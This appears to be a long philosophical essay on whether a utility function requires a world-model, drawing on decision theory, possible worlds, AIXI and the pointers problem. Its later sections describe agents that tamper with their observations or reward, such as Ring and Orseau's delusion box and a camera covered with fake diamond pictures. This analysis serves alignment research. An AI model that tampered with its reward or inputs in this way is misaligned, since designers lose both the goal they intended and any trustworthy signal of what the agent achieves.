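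The longest exchange was about the word "today". A commenter described an agent that wakes on seven successive days, each time with its memory erased, and has to pick one of two envelopes. Which envelope holds the money depends on the agent's earlier choices. If the agent always picks envelope 1, the money is there on the first day and in envelope 2 on the other six. That suggests a probability of 1/7 for "today the money is in envelope 1". But an agent with that belief would pick envelope 2, and then the money would be in envelope 1 on six days out of seven. The commenter argued that no probability is right, because "today the money is in envelope 1" is true on some days and false on others, and so isn't a proposition.

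Herrmann and colleagues replied that richness only requires the algebra to include the agent's actual beliefs, accurate or not. They accepted that "today" needs a precise meaning, and that in some cases the agent may have no stable belief to settle on. The commenter wanted to restrict the algebra to well-defined events, which would keep "today" out of the domain of Des even for an agent that wakes up wondering which envelope to open.

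## The argument that a utility function needs a world-model

Savage and Jeffrey disagree about what a utility function ranks, but both start from a set of items that somebody has already supplied. There is an argument that nobody could supply it without a world-model. It has four premises:

1. To specify a function, one has to specify its domain.
2. A utility function ranks possible futures, and an agent can consider a possible future only by describing or predicting it.
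3. A state space determines which descriptions are possible and which of them count as different.
4. A state space is part of a world-model.

Therefore, nobody can specify a utility function without at least part of a world-model.

The premise about domains still holds when a rule covers items that nobody has listed, because anyone who states the rule has already decided which differences between items can affect their utility. For example, "Assign each breakfast the number of eggs in it" covers breakfasts that nobody has thought of yet. But it distinguishes breakfasts only by their number of eggs, and it is undefined for anything that doesn't contain a definite number of eggs.

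*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) illustrates both halves of the premise about state spaces with a planner who is deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. If the planner has never thought of tsunamis, "a tsunami floods the plant" is not one of the planner's possibilities and has no utility. If the planner has thought of tsunamis but not of the directions they might come from, a flood from the east and a flood from the west are the same possibility and can't have different utilities. Bolker's algebra of propositions contains no complete states, but an agent that uses it still needs a stock of propositions, so the premise still holds if "state space" includes such an algebra.

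The last premise is true by definition, because a world-model consists of a state space and probabilities over it. But the argument shows only that utility depends on the state space, and leaves open whether it also depends on the probabilities. A cook who could list every possible breakfast, but had no idea how likely any of them was, could still say which were better, and could even have cardinal utilities by comparing lotteries with stated odds.

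### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that a utility function depends on a world-model may have any of three conclusions in mind.

| Conclusion | What it claims | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some state space | Whoever specifies a utility function has to use a state space. | The four premises |
| The agent's own state space | An agent's utility function has to be defined on the states that this agent distinguishes. | The four premises, and the assumption that the function must describe futures as the agent does |
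| No meaning outside the model | The function applies only to the agent's modelled states, and there is no fact about how well the outside world satisfies it. | Everything above, and the assumption that modelled states don't stand for anything outside the model |

The first two are easy to confuse because the second premise is ambiguous. The "agent" who must describe a future could be the one whose preferences the function represents, or anyone who writes the function down. Suppose a café owner records only how many eggs end up in each of a cook's omelettes. The list "six, five, none" is a state space, and the owner can define a utility function on it, even though the cook also cares about washing saucers. The owner's state space is therefore enough if we only need some state space.

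None of the four premises supports the conclusion that utility has no meaning outside the model. A cook who can describe an omelette only in the cook's own terms may still be describing a real omelette. If values are defined over modelled states, whether it is a type error to try to satisfy them in the outside world, as some people claim, depends on what those states refer to.

### Possible worlds that nobody has to describe

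Philosophers have proposed the set of all possible worlds, W, as a domain that would exist even if no agent had a model of anything. Most of us think that things could have gone differently; for example, a star might never have formed. However things had gone, they would have been part of one all-inclusive situation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* calls a world. On this view, the actual world is one of many possible worlds, and a utility function u : W → ℝ assigns a real number to each.

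David Lewis thought that these worlds literally exist. Bricker (2014) explains in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* that Lewis held our entire cosmos to be one of a vast number, with no causal connections or distances in space or time between them. On his view, donkeys talk and pigs fly in some of them, and these animals are as real and concrete as ours.

In *Possible Worlds*, Stalnaker quotes Lewis's argument for this view. The argument starts from our belief that there are many "ways things could have been". Read literally, this means that certain entities exist, which Lewis calls possible worlds. Stalnaker points out that Lewis didn't consider the argument decisive. It only puts the burden on the sceptic to show that the literal reading causes problems and that another reading avoids them.

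One can accept possible worlds without accepting more than one concrete world. A summary on PhilArchive describes Stalnaker as an actualist who takes merely possible worlds to be uninstantiated properties, meaning properties that nothing actually has. These properties are ways the concrete world might have been. If they exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, they also give a utility function a domain that doesn't depend on a world-model.

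But a function can exist even if no one has specified it. If the set W exists, so does every function from W to the real numbers, including one that counts the talking donkeys in each world and one that assigns 7 to every world. Something has to determine which of these functions is a particular agent's utility function.

Suppose worlds differ only in whether the cook gets an omelette, whether there is a saucer to wash, and whether a certain distant star is shining. There are then eight possible worlds. The cook has never thought about the star, so the cook's preferences provide at most four utilities, one for each combination of omelette and saucer. We could extend these to all eight worlds by ignoring the star, but then we would be using the cook's state space to decide which worlds get the same number. We could also add 1 to the utility of every world in which the star is shining and subtract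 1 from the others. If the star is equally likely to be shining or not, whatever the cook does, the expected utility of each act stays the same. The same is true if we use 2 or 100 instead of 1, and the cook's preferences don't determine which version is correct.

A realist about worlds could answer that the correct function gives the utilities the cook would assign after learning about the star. This rule mentions no state space and may well pick out a single function. However, the cook would need a larger state space to think about the star. The rule also gives a definite answer only if the cook's reaction doesn't depend on how somebody explains the star.

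On a more modest view, possible worlds are built from descriptions. Gaifman and Liu mention that in Ramsey's system a world can be a *maximally consistent* set of propositions, meaning that adding any other would produce a contradiction. Three independent propositions give eight worlds, and a fourth gives sixteen. On this view, even the existence of the utility function's domain depends on which propositions are available.

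Lewis's worlds are therefore a good reply to the claim that a utility function can't exist without a model. They are a weaker reply to the claim that nobody can specify a utility function without a model, since we still have to connect an agent's preferences to worlds the agent has never distinguished between.

### When an observer supplies the states

On the *revealed-preference* view, a utility function summarizes an agent's choices. The observer decides how to divide up the possibilities, and the agent may have no view about how to divide them. This is compatible with the conclusion that a utility function needs some state space, but it casts doubt on whether that state space must be the agent's own.

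Dietrich distinguishes the concepts an observer ascribes to an agent from the agent's real concepts, which the observer may not know. An observer might ascribe concepts based on how somebody presented the choice, what the agent says when asked, common sense, evidence about the agent's brain, which options are available, or which options the agent treats differently when choosing. According to Dietrich, Savage meant the agent's real concepts, while mainstream behaviourist economists prefer ascribed ones because they want everything in the theory to be observable.

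Dietrich thinks that agents should have preferences only over things they can conceive, but he admits that one can translate these preferences into an observer's more detailed terms. He models each of the agent's outcomes as a set of more detailed "objective" outcomes, though the agent needn't think of it as a set. For example, someone can want close friends without having any idea of the many situations that would count as having them.

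In one of Dietrich's examples, an agent is thinking only about whether it will be rich or poor and whether a coin will land heads or tails. Some act will make the agent rich on heads and poor on tails, but will also make it ill if the weather is cold. To the agent, this is just a bet on a coin. An observer who assigned a low utility to "rich and ill" might wrongly predict that the agent would turn the bet down in cold weather. If the agent isn't thinking about the coin either, it can't represent the act, and his model makes no prediction about whether the agent will choose it.

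So an observer can use a different state space from the agent's, but it has to include every distinction that affects the agent's choices, and the observer has to assign the same utility to states that the agent doesn't distinguish. The café owner who counts only eggs fails the first condition, because the cook's choice of dish also depends on the washing-up.

An observer who can predict every choice an agent makes may still not know what the agent wants. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg criticise the use of representation theorems to find this out. Such a theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. This doesn't show that the agent actually does so, just as being able to represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one.

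They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, has his beliefs and utilities replaced with those of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences stay the same. The theorem still assigns him his original probabilities and utilities, which are now wrong. In another of their examples, Jones wants nothing more than to drink a glass of whisky but pours it down the sink, so his behaviour fits the utility function of a puritan.

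Defenders of the theorem can add the claim that the utilities it produces are the agent's actual utilities. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this claim is empirical or a definition. If it is empirical, the evidence is against it, because people often violate the conditions of the theorem. Many shoppers would cross town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. We could attribute these choices to a special love of large percentage discounts, but if we count every impulse and bias as part of utility, then utility becomes just whatever is left of a preference after we subtract belief.

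The claim could be about imaginary people whose preferences meet the conditions, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that we have no evidence about such people's minds. If the claim is instead a definition, most of us don't have utilities in the defined sense. Those who do have them maximise expected utility automatically, so there is no point in telling them they should.

Gaifman and Liu point out that the cook in the omelette example forms a preference between the bowl and the saucer by considering how likely the egg is to be good and how annoying it is to wash a saucer, rather than consulting a ready-made preference. A representation theorem works in the opposite direction, from preferences to probabilities and utilities. Gaifman and Liu add that with only two states of nature, as in this example, preferences generally aren't enough to determine either the probabilities or the utilities.

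This criticism supports the need for the agent's own state space, but only for agents that have utilities. If wanting an omelette is a fact about the cook's mind, the café owner's categories may not match what the cook wants. But Meacham and Weisberg don't prove that minds contain anything like a utility function. They think psychologists will have to find out whether such quantities exist and how they behave. If they don't exist, the only utility function available may be an observer's, which needs only the observer's states.

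### Acting well from habit

An agent might also do well without considering possible futures. A cook who always breaks eggs into a saucer first avoids ruined omelettes without predicting anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more generally in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this has a limit. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with some fixed probability P. The agent can always see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and follows a deterministic rule that maps its goal and history to an action.

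Goals can be simple, such as "eventually reach state s", or sequences of simple goals that the agent has to achieve in order. They can also be either-or combinations of sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Let n be the maximum depth, and suppose that for every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can see how the agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

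|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals whose chances of success depend on P. Suppose a cook tosses an omelette, and it lands whole with probability 0.7. The cook can try for "at most r of the next ten tosses land whole" or for "more than r do", and has to commit to one of them with the first action. For r = 6, the chance of at most six whole omelettes is 0.35, so an optimal cook tries for more than six. For r = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so the cook switches to that goal. The cook's choices alone suggest a probability of about 0.7, because the switch comes at 7 out of 10.

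An agent that isn't optimal may switch in the wrong place, so the estimate is less accurate. If n is 101, δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075. Raising δ to 0.5, which allows the agent to succeed only half as often as an optimal one, increases the maximum error only to 0.1. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may act as if the event never happens.

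An agent that never looks more than one step ahead can still rely on habit. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it has to reach with its next step, its behaviour needn't contain any information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is.

They also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

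This is stronger evidence than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's older "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves only that a certain kind of controller follows a deterministic rule. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state.

Their theorem leaves a lot open about utility functions, though, because it requires competence at many different goals, and an agent with one fixed utility function may be good only at satisfying that one. If the saucer is always the best choice in a certain kitchen, a cook who wants only omelettes can do as well as possible by choosing it out of habit. The theorem doesn't apply to this cook.

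The theorem also needs a state space before anyone can state a goal, because it defines goals as sets of states and actions. The procedure then finds the probabilities of moving between those states, not the states themselves. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

Richens and colleagues point out a different gap in Savage's theorem, which is that we may be able to fit a utility function and beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about its environment. Their own theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities because it assumes that the agent really succeeds. If we assume instead that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own world-model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

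*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't always see which state they are in. The agent's chance of success must now be more than half the best possible chance. The proof offers the agent two goals at a time, and an agent that chose between them by tossing a coin would always get at least half the best possible chance without revealing anything.

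Cifuentes also finds a simpler set of questions for deterministic agents. Suppose the cook can try for either three whole omelettes in a row or one broken one. The chance of three whole ones is 0.7³ = 0.343 and the chance of a broken one is 0.3, so the cook tries for the three whole ones. If we ask for four in a row instead, the chance drops to 0.240 and the cook tries for the broken one. If the cook is optimal, we can infer from these two choices alone that the probability of a whole omelette is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

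Oddly, in the extension to hidden states, an agent that does well at these goals must have information about the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Moving at random is also good enough after the first action, because the agent has unlimited time. The agent needs the information only to choose which of the two goals to try for. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

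If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. So how much of the world a competent agent must model depends on what its goals are about. These theorems assume a domain for the goals, and the need for accurate probabilities follows from it.

### Whether values change with every belief

An agent revises its world-model whenever it learns something, so if its utility function depends on that model, its values might seem to change with every piece of news. That would be a reason to doubt the argument, since a cook who learns that the eggs are old doesn't usually acquire new tastes.

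The cook's news changes the probabilities but not the utility of a complete world-state, which depends only on the state space. A complete world-state leaves no uncertainty to average over, so the cook can assign it a number without knowing how likely it is. Most other things people evaluate leave some uncertainty.

| What the agent evaluates | Needs a state space | Needs probabilities |
|---|---|---|
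| A complete world-state | yes | no |
| An act with uncertain results | yes | yes |
| A proposition that is true in several world-states | yes | yes |

News about old eggs therefore changes the cook's expected utilities and Jeffrey's desirabilities, but not the utility of any complete world-state. If we call all of these numbers "values", then values do change with beliefs, but only because some of the numbers combine tastes with forecasts.

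"Complete" here means complete according to the agent's model. Dietrich discusses an outcome, "rich", that covers being very rich and being moderately rich. An agent that distinguishes the two can take the probability-weighted average of their utilities, as in Jeffrey's theory, so the utility of "rich" changes with its beliefs.

But an agent that has never distinguished the two levels of wealth has no separate utilities for them to average. "Rich" is one of its most specific outcomes, and the agent can assign it a utility that doesn't depend on any probabilities. Dietrich includes the averaging rule as a classical benchmark but doubts that an agent could follow it without being aware of the finer outcomes.

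The state space can also affect the probabilities. In another of Dietrich's examples, someone who treats "war between two countries" as a single possibility finds it likely. When the same person divides it into the first country attacking the second and the second attacking the first, each seems implausible, so war seems unlikely. The expected utility of an act can therefore change with the state space even if the utility of every outcome stays the same.

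All this keeps news from changing an agent's utilities only if the agent can describe the news in its existing state space and that space contains complete states, which Bolker's atomless algebra lacks.

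## Ranking observations or ranking modelled states

The argument for a world-model assumes that a utility function ranks ways the world might turn out. An agent could instead rank only what it observes. A cook can tell one sight or smell from another without knowing what causes either. A utility function over observations therefore seems to need a list of possible observations but no theory of what causes them.

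### Utility over histories

Let A be a finite set of actions and O a finite set of observations. At each step the agent performs one action and then receives one observation. A *history* h is a record of these actions and observations, such as (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂), and H is the set of all finite histories. A utility function with the signature u : H → [0,1] gives each history a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a cook can press a button or wait, and then sees a light that is on or off. Each step can go four ways, so there are 4³ = 64 histories of three steps. The cook could define u(h) as the share of steps on which the light was on, so that (press, on, press, off, wait, on) gets 2/3. The cook needn't know what the light indicates, but somebody still has to decide that the light has two settings and that its brightness doesn't count, so the set of histories H is itself a simple state space.

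The upper limit of 1 matters. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves that if an agent's utilities have no limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof applies to an agent whose utility function is defined on infinite sequences of perceptions and whose hypotheses about its environment include every computable function. De Blanc calls one of its assumptions perhaps "not-so-plausible".

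De Blanc's agent has to predict what it will perceive, so it needs hypotheses even though its utility function doesn't refer to them. Similarly, the cook can't choose between pressing the button and waiting without a belief about what the button does to the light.

If ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent gives to observation o after history h and action a, then, leaving aside how much later steps count, the agent evaluates actions and histories like this:

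v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = u(h) + max v(ha)

The sum runs over possible observations and the maximum over possible actions. ρ contains all the predictions, and u only scores the resulting histories. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes another tradition, which represents an agent's goals as a probability distribution g over observations instead of a utility function. The formula u = Σ log g(x), summed over the observations x in a trajectory, translates between the two. Both traditions start from a world-model.

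The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Each of AIXI's observations includes a number, the reward, and AIXI tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards. In the notation above, u(h) is the last reward in h. AIXI predicts using every computer program that would have produced its observations so far, and gives a program of n bits weight 2⁻ⁿ. No computer could run this calculation. AIXI's world-model is about as large as any that has been defined, but its utility function uses only the latest reward.

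*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function u over histories. Some of AIXI's programs eventually stop producing observations, and the domain of u depends on how this is interpreted. If it means that the agent might die, u needs values for histories that end. If it means only that the program has nothing more to predict, u needs values only for infinite histories, but there must also be a rule for dealing with ignorance.

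The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the history has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If an ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1.

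Now suppose the agent treats an ending as ignorance of what comes next and assumes the worst reward on the list from then on, which is 1 because the list contains only 1 and 2. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should choose it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these endings tend to coincide with death. A list of possible observations therefore doesn't fully determine what u has to rank.

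### The delusion box

An agent that cares only about its observations can satisfy itself by changing them. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with the *delusion box*, an imaginary device in the agent's environment that applies a function d : O → O to each observation before the agent receives it. The agent chooses d as part of its action. At first the box leaves every observation unchanged.

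Ring and Orseau's first agent seeks reward, as AIXI does, and the largest possible reward is 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be its average reward if it doesn't use the box. If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so this is worth at least P. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so this is worth at most P · r + (1 − P). The agent will certainly use the box once

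P > P · r + 1 − P, which means P > 1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.75, using the box is worth at least 0.75 and ignoring it at most 0.70. The threshold is higher for a more successful agent, rising to 0.91 if r is 0.9. But it is below 1 whenever r is below 1, so an agent that can become sure enough of the box will end up using it. The agent may well start using it below the threshold, because the calculation assumes the worst about using the box and the best about ignoring it.

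The second agent has a goal that it recognises from its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the box could display success in three steps and real success would take five, the agent should use the box if P exceeds 2³⁻⁵ = 1/4. A third agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show something predictable.

Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, keeps observing the world. Its utility function is u(h) = −ρ(h), so it prefers histories that it thought unlikely. It has little to learn from a box it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal version of this agent won't use the box consistently. They offer most of these results as "arguments" rather than proofs.

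A utility function over histories therefore needn't lead an agent to the box. But the knowledge-seeker's and prediction-seeker's functions both contain ρ, the agent's own probabilities, so two agents that started with different beliefs would give the same history different utilities. Of the four functions, only the reward-seeker's and the goal-seeker's rank observations without using a model.

The word "delusion" reflects the designer's point of view. The reward-seeker need not be wrong about anything, since it can leave its other observations intact and know that it programmed the reward. It gets what its utility function ranks highest. The designer wanted something that isn't in the function's domain, such as a clean kitchen.

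### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes a similar choice. Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank, and you have to decide whether to plug in for life. If you rank only how your life feels from the inside, you should plug in, provided the machine offers better experiences than you would otherwise have. Most people say they wouldn't. Nozick concluded from this that something besides experience matters to us, perhaps living in contact with reality.

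De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, thinks the refusals are poor evidence for this. He attributes them to *status quo bias*, a preference for keeping things as they are, as does Weijers in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. Someone with this bias would refuse to enter the machine, but might also refuse to leave it after learning they had been inside all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes such criticisms as a trend in the literature and also covers objections to them.

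If the critics are right, we can't tell from the refusals whether people value contact with reality or only experience. A refusal is also compatible with u : H → [0,1], because a history includes actions and someone could give a low utility to every history that includes plugging in.

A designer could use the same trick against the delusion box. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that if some fixed policy reliably performs a task, a reward function on histories can be written to reward the agent only while it has followed that policy. In the paper's example, an agent is supposed to gather diamonds but can stick fake pictures of diamonds on its camera. It gets reward only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and stops. This works, but the designer wants a function that recognises diamonds, and a designer who already knew the correct steps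 could simply program the agent to take them.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts with the example of his dogs. He can't see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares whether they are happy, and he uses his mental model of the house to judge that they are. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

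He defines an artificial agent's utility function the same way, in two steps. First, the agent infers a model q from its history h. Each candidate model is a program that produces observations, partly at random, and the agent picks the one with the highest P(h | q) · 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits.

For example, one program might produce a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its weight is twice as large, so the agent picks the coin program. After ten observations with eight 1s, the first program gives the history almost seven times the probability that the coin program does, which more than offsets the coin program's doubled weight.

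In the second step, the agent considers what might be happening inside the model. A program can have internal states that never appear in the observations. If z is a possible history of those hidden states, then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here u_q measures how good the hidden history z is, and the agent averages u_q over every z, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to the dogs resting, which has value 1, and probability 0.1 to the dogs having got into the rubbish, which has value 0.2. Then u(h) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

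The result still has the signature u : H → [0,1]. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent's belief can't contain more information than the history it was formed from, so a reward function on histories can capture any task that a reward function on beliefs can. But the designer doesn't know q in advance, so the function they write has to take a model as input and return a utility function. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, makes this explicit with a utility function that takes two arguments, the history from which the agent learns its model and the history it evaluates.

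### A hidden variable worth watching

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three hidden variables, s, v and w, each 0 or 1. At every step, w takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of w. The new s is 1 if the previous values of v and w differed and 0 if they were the same, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped.

The agent normally sees s and v but not w. It can also use a delusion box to replace what it sees with values it chooses. At each step, it gets a utility of 1 if a number it outputs matches w, and 0 otherwise. Its actions don't affect the hidden variables.

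During a training period, the agent has a different utility function that makes it learn the environment. It finds that the values it sees usually repeat every seven steps. Two binary variables have only four combinations, too few for a seven-step cycle, so the model needs a third. If the agent uses the box for a few steps and then stops, the cycle has usually kept its place, so its position must be stored outside the agent's observations. Hibbard wrote a program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules fitted the cycle.

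After training, the agent switches to the utility function the designer wanted, which gives a score of 1 for matching "the environment variable that is not observed". In the learned model, this description fits w.

An agent that keeps looking can match w every time, because w is a copy of the s it saw one step earlier. (Hibbard's book says that it will be right on 0.99 of steps, but his equations give 1.) An agent that switches on the box has to rely on what it saw before:

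| Step after the last look | Noisy steps that matter | Chance of matching w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9802 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9706 |

At the fourth step, the agent's guess is right if neither or both of the two noisy steps went the wrong way, since two errors cancel out. The chance of that is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. With more noisy steps, the chance falls towards 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Even one step with the box on lowers the expected score at the next step by 0.01. The agent gains nothing in return, because fake values of s and v don't change w, so it leaves the box off.

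An agent that ranked observations could behave very differently in the same environment. Suppose it got a utility of 1 whenever the first number it saw was 1. By looking, it would average about 0.5 per step, since s is 1 half the time. With the box, it would get 1 at every step.

In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can normally see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. An agent that can see the variable predicts correctly three times out of four and has an even chance the fourth time, for an average of 0.875. If the delusion box replaced its observations, its average would be 0.5. The box could display the value the agent had predicted, but this wouldn't raise the agent's utility, because the utility function depends on the modelled variable rather than the display.

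### When looking is worth nothing

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his method with examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid the box. His general reason for expecting this is that maximising utility requires accurate estimates of the hidden variables, which in turn require observations.

But both examples reward the agent for being right. Suppose the agent instead got a utility of 1 whenever w was 1, whatever number it output. It can't affect w, so looking would make it more certain of its score without raising the score it expects. It would have no reason to use or avoid the box. Better estimates raise expected utility only when they help the agent choose a better action.

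Hibbard mentions that looking also loses its value in a deterministic environment, because an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything from then on. If the noise in the first example were zero, the blind agent would match w forever. In his later book, he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly.

The method also depends on the model being good. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard thinks an agent with a model this poor will have simpler and more serious problems than delusion boxes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise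 the agent could earn reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

### How much the designer has to know

The phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" worked because exactly one variable in the learned model fitted it. If the agent had learned a model with no unobserved variable, or with two, the utility function would have had nothing definite to score. A designer who wrote "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" would be assuming that the agent's model will contain something recognisable as John Smith, and something recognisable as his health. If it doesn't, the agent either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. (Even if there is a match, it is a variable in the model, and whether that variable refers to anything real is a separate question.)

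Hibbard distinguishes three situations according to what the designer knows about the environment beforehand:

- The designer knows it completely, as with chess, and can program both the model and a utility function on its states.
- The designer knows something about it, but it is too complex to program in full. Hibbard puts the physical world here. The designer writes descriptions, which can include text, images and sounds, and the agent matches them to structures in the model it learns. Matches may change as the model does.
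- The designer knows nothing about it. A model-based utility function is then impossible, because there is nothing to describe.

In the last situation, the designer can still write down a utility function over observations, but Hibbard doubts that this helps. A designer who doesn't know what causes the observations can't tell which of them would be good to have. A designer who relies on a reward signal is not an exception, because they already know something important about the environment, namely that its rewards will accurately indicate what the agent should do.

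The cook with the light is in this position. The cook can define a utility function on all 64 histories without knowing what the light means, and can rank "off" above "on" as easily as the reverse. To have a reason to choose one ranking over the other, the cook would need to know whether the light means that breakfast is ready or that the kitchen is on fire.

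## Whether the function ranks the model or the world

Once the cook knows what the light means, "breakfast is ready" and "the kitchen is on fire" are states in the cook's model, and a utility function can rank them. But the cook wants breakfast to be ready in the real kitchen, not just in the model.

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes this as a conflict between two things that both seem true of human values. People want others to actually be happy, not just look happy. Yet "others" and "happy" are *latent variables* in each person's model, quantities the person infers rather than observes directly. The inputs to a person's utility function can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, since people had values long before anyone knew of quantum fields. They can't be the person's own estimates either, because if your friend hides her misery behind a smile, you may believe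 she is happy, but you don't have what you wanted for her. The inputs seem to be the actual state of the world, described using the person's latent variables, which may not correspond to anything that exists.

A latent variable feels to the person who has the model like a *pointer*, a programmer's term for a value that records where to find something else. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, each latent variable points to in the physical world or in another agent's model. Wentworth wants to solve it so that an AI system could pursue what people value, but the problem arises for any utility function on latent variables.

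### A causal graph with hidden variables

Wentworth's person is an idealised expected utility maximiser whose world-model is a *causal graph*, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The person chooses the act a that maximises

E[ u(X) | do(A = a) ]

where X stands for all the variables in the graph and A is the one that the person controls. The expression do(A = a) means that the person sets A to a, as opposed to finding out that A equals a.

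Suppose the cook wants a guest to be happy, so that u is 1 if she is and 0 if she isn't. The cook thinks she is equally likely to be happy or not, and that she smiles with probability 0.9 if she is happy and 0.3 if she isn't. If the cook sees her smile, the probability that she is happy rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the cook makes her smile by pointing a camera at her, the probability stays at 0.5, because in the cook's model happiness causes smiling but smiling doesn't cause happiness.

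After an ordinary smile, the cook's expected utility is 0.75, which is an average over hidden possibilities, as in Hibbard's formula. The utility itself is either 0 or 1, and the cook may never find out which.

A person's graph covers far more than anyone could think through. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth explains how a finite mind could have such a model. A short computer program can define an infinite list and work out only the entries requested, and a person could similarly fill in details of the world on demand. The person also doesn't have to evaluate the whole utility function. If u(X) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + … and a decision affects only X₃, they only need to compare f₃ for each option. Most of what we do has no predictable effect on a random person in Mumbai, so we can value that person's happiness without ever thinking about them.

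Averaging in this way gives a utility function on acts and observations alone that leads to the same choices, so somebody watching the cook couldn't tell that u depends on happiness. The cook's averaged function assigns 0.75 to an unprompted smile, 0.125 to the lack of one, and 0.5 to a smile for the camera. A second cook who wanted the same thing, but thought this guest smiled at everyone, would have to assign 0.5 to an unprompted smile.

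### Strangers, a hidden atrocity, ghosts and depression

The people you will never meet are real, and the concept of happiness applies to them as it does to anyone else, but you have no estimate of how happy they are. Your behaviour also doesn't reveal how much you care about their happiness, just as the cook's choices couldn't reveal the value of a distant star that no act affects.

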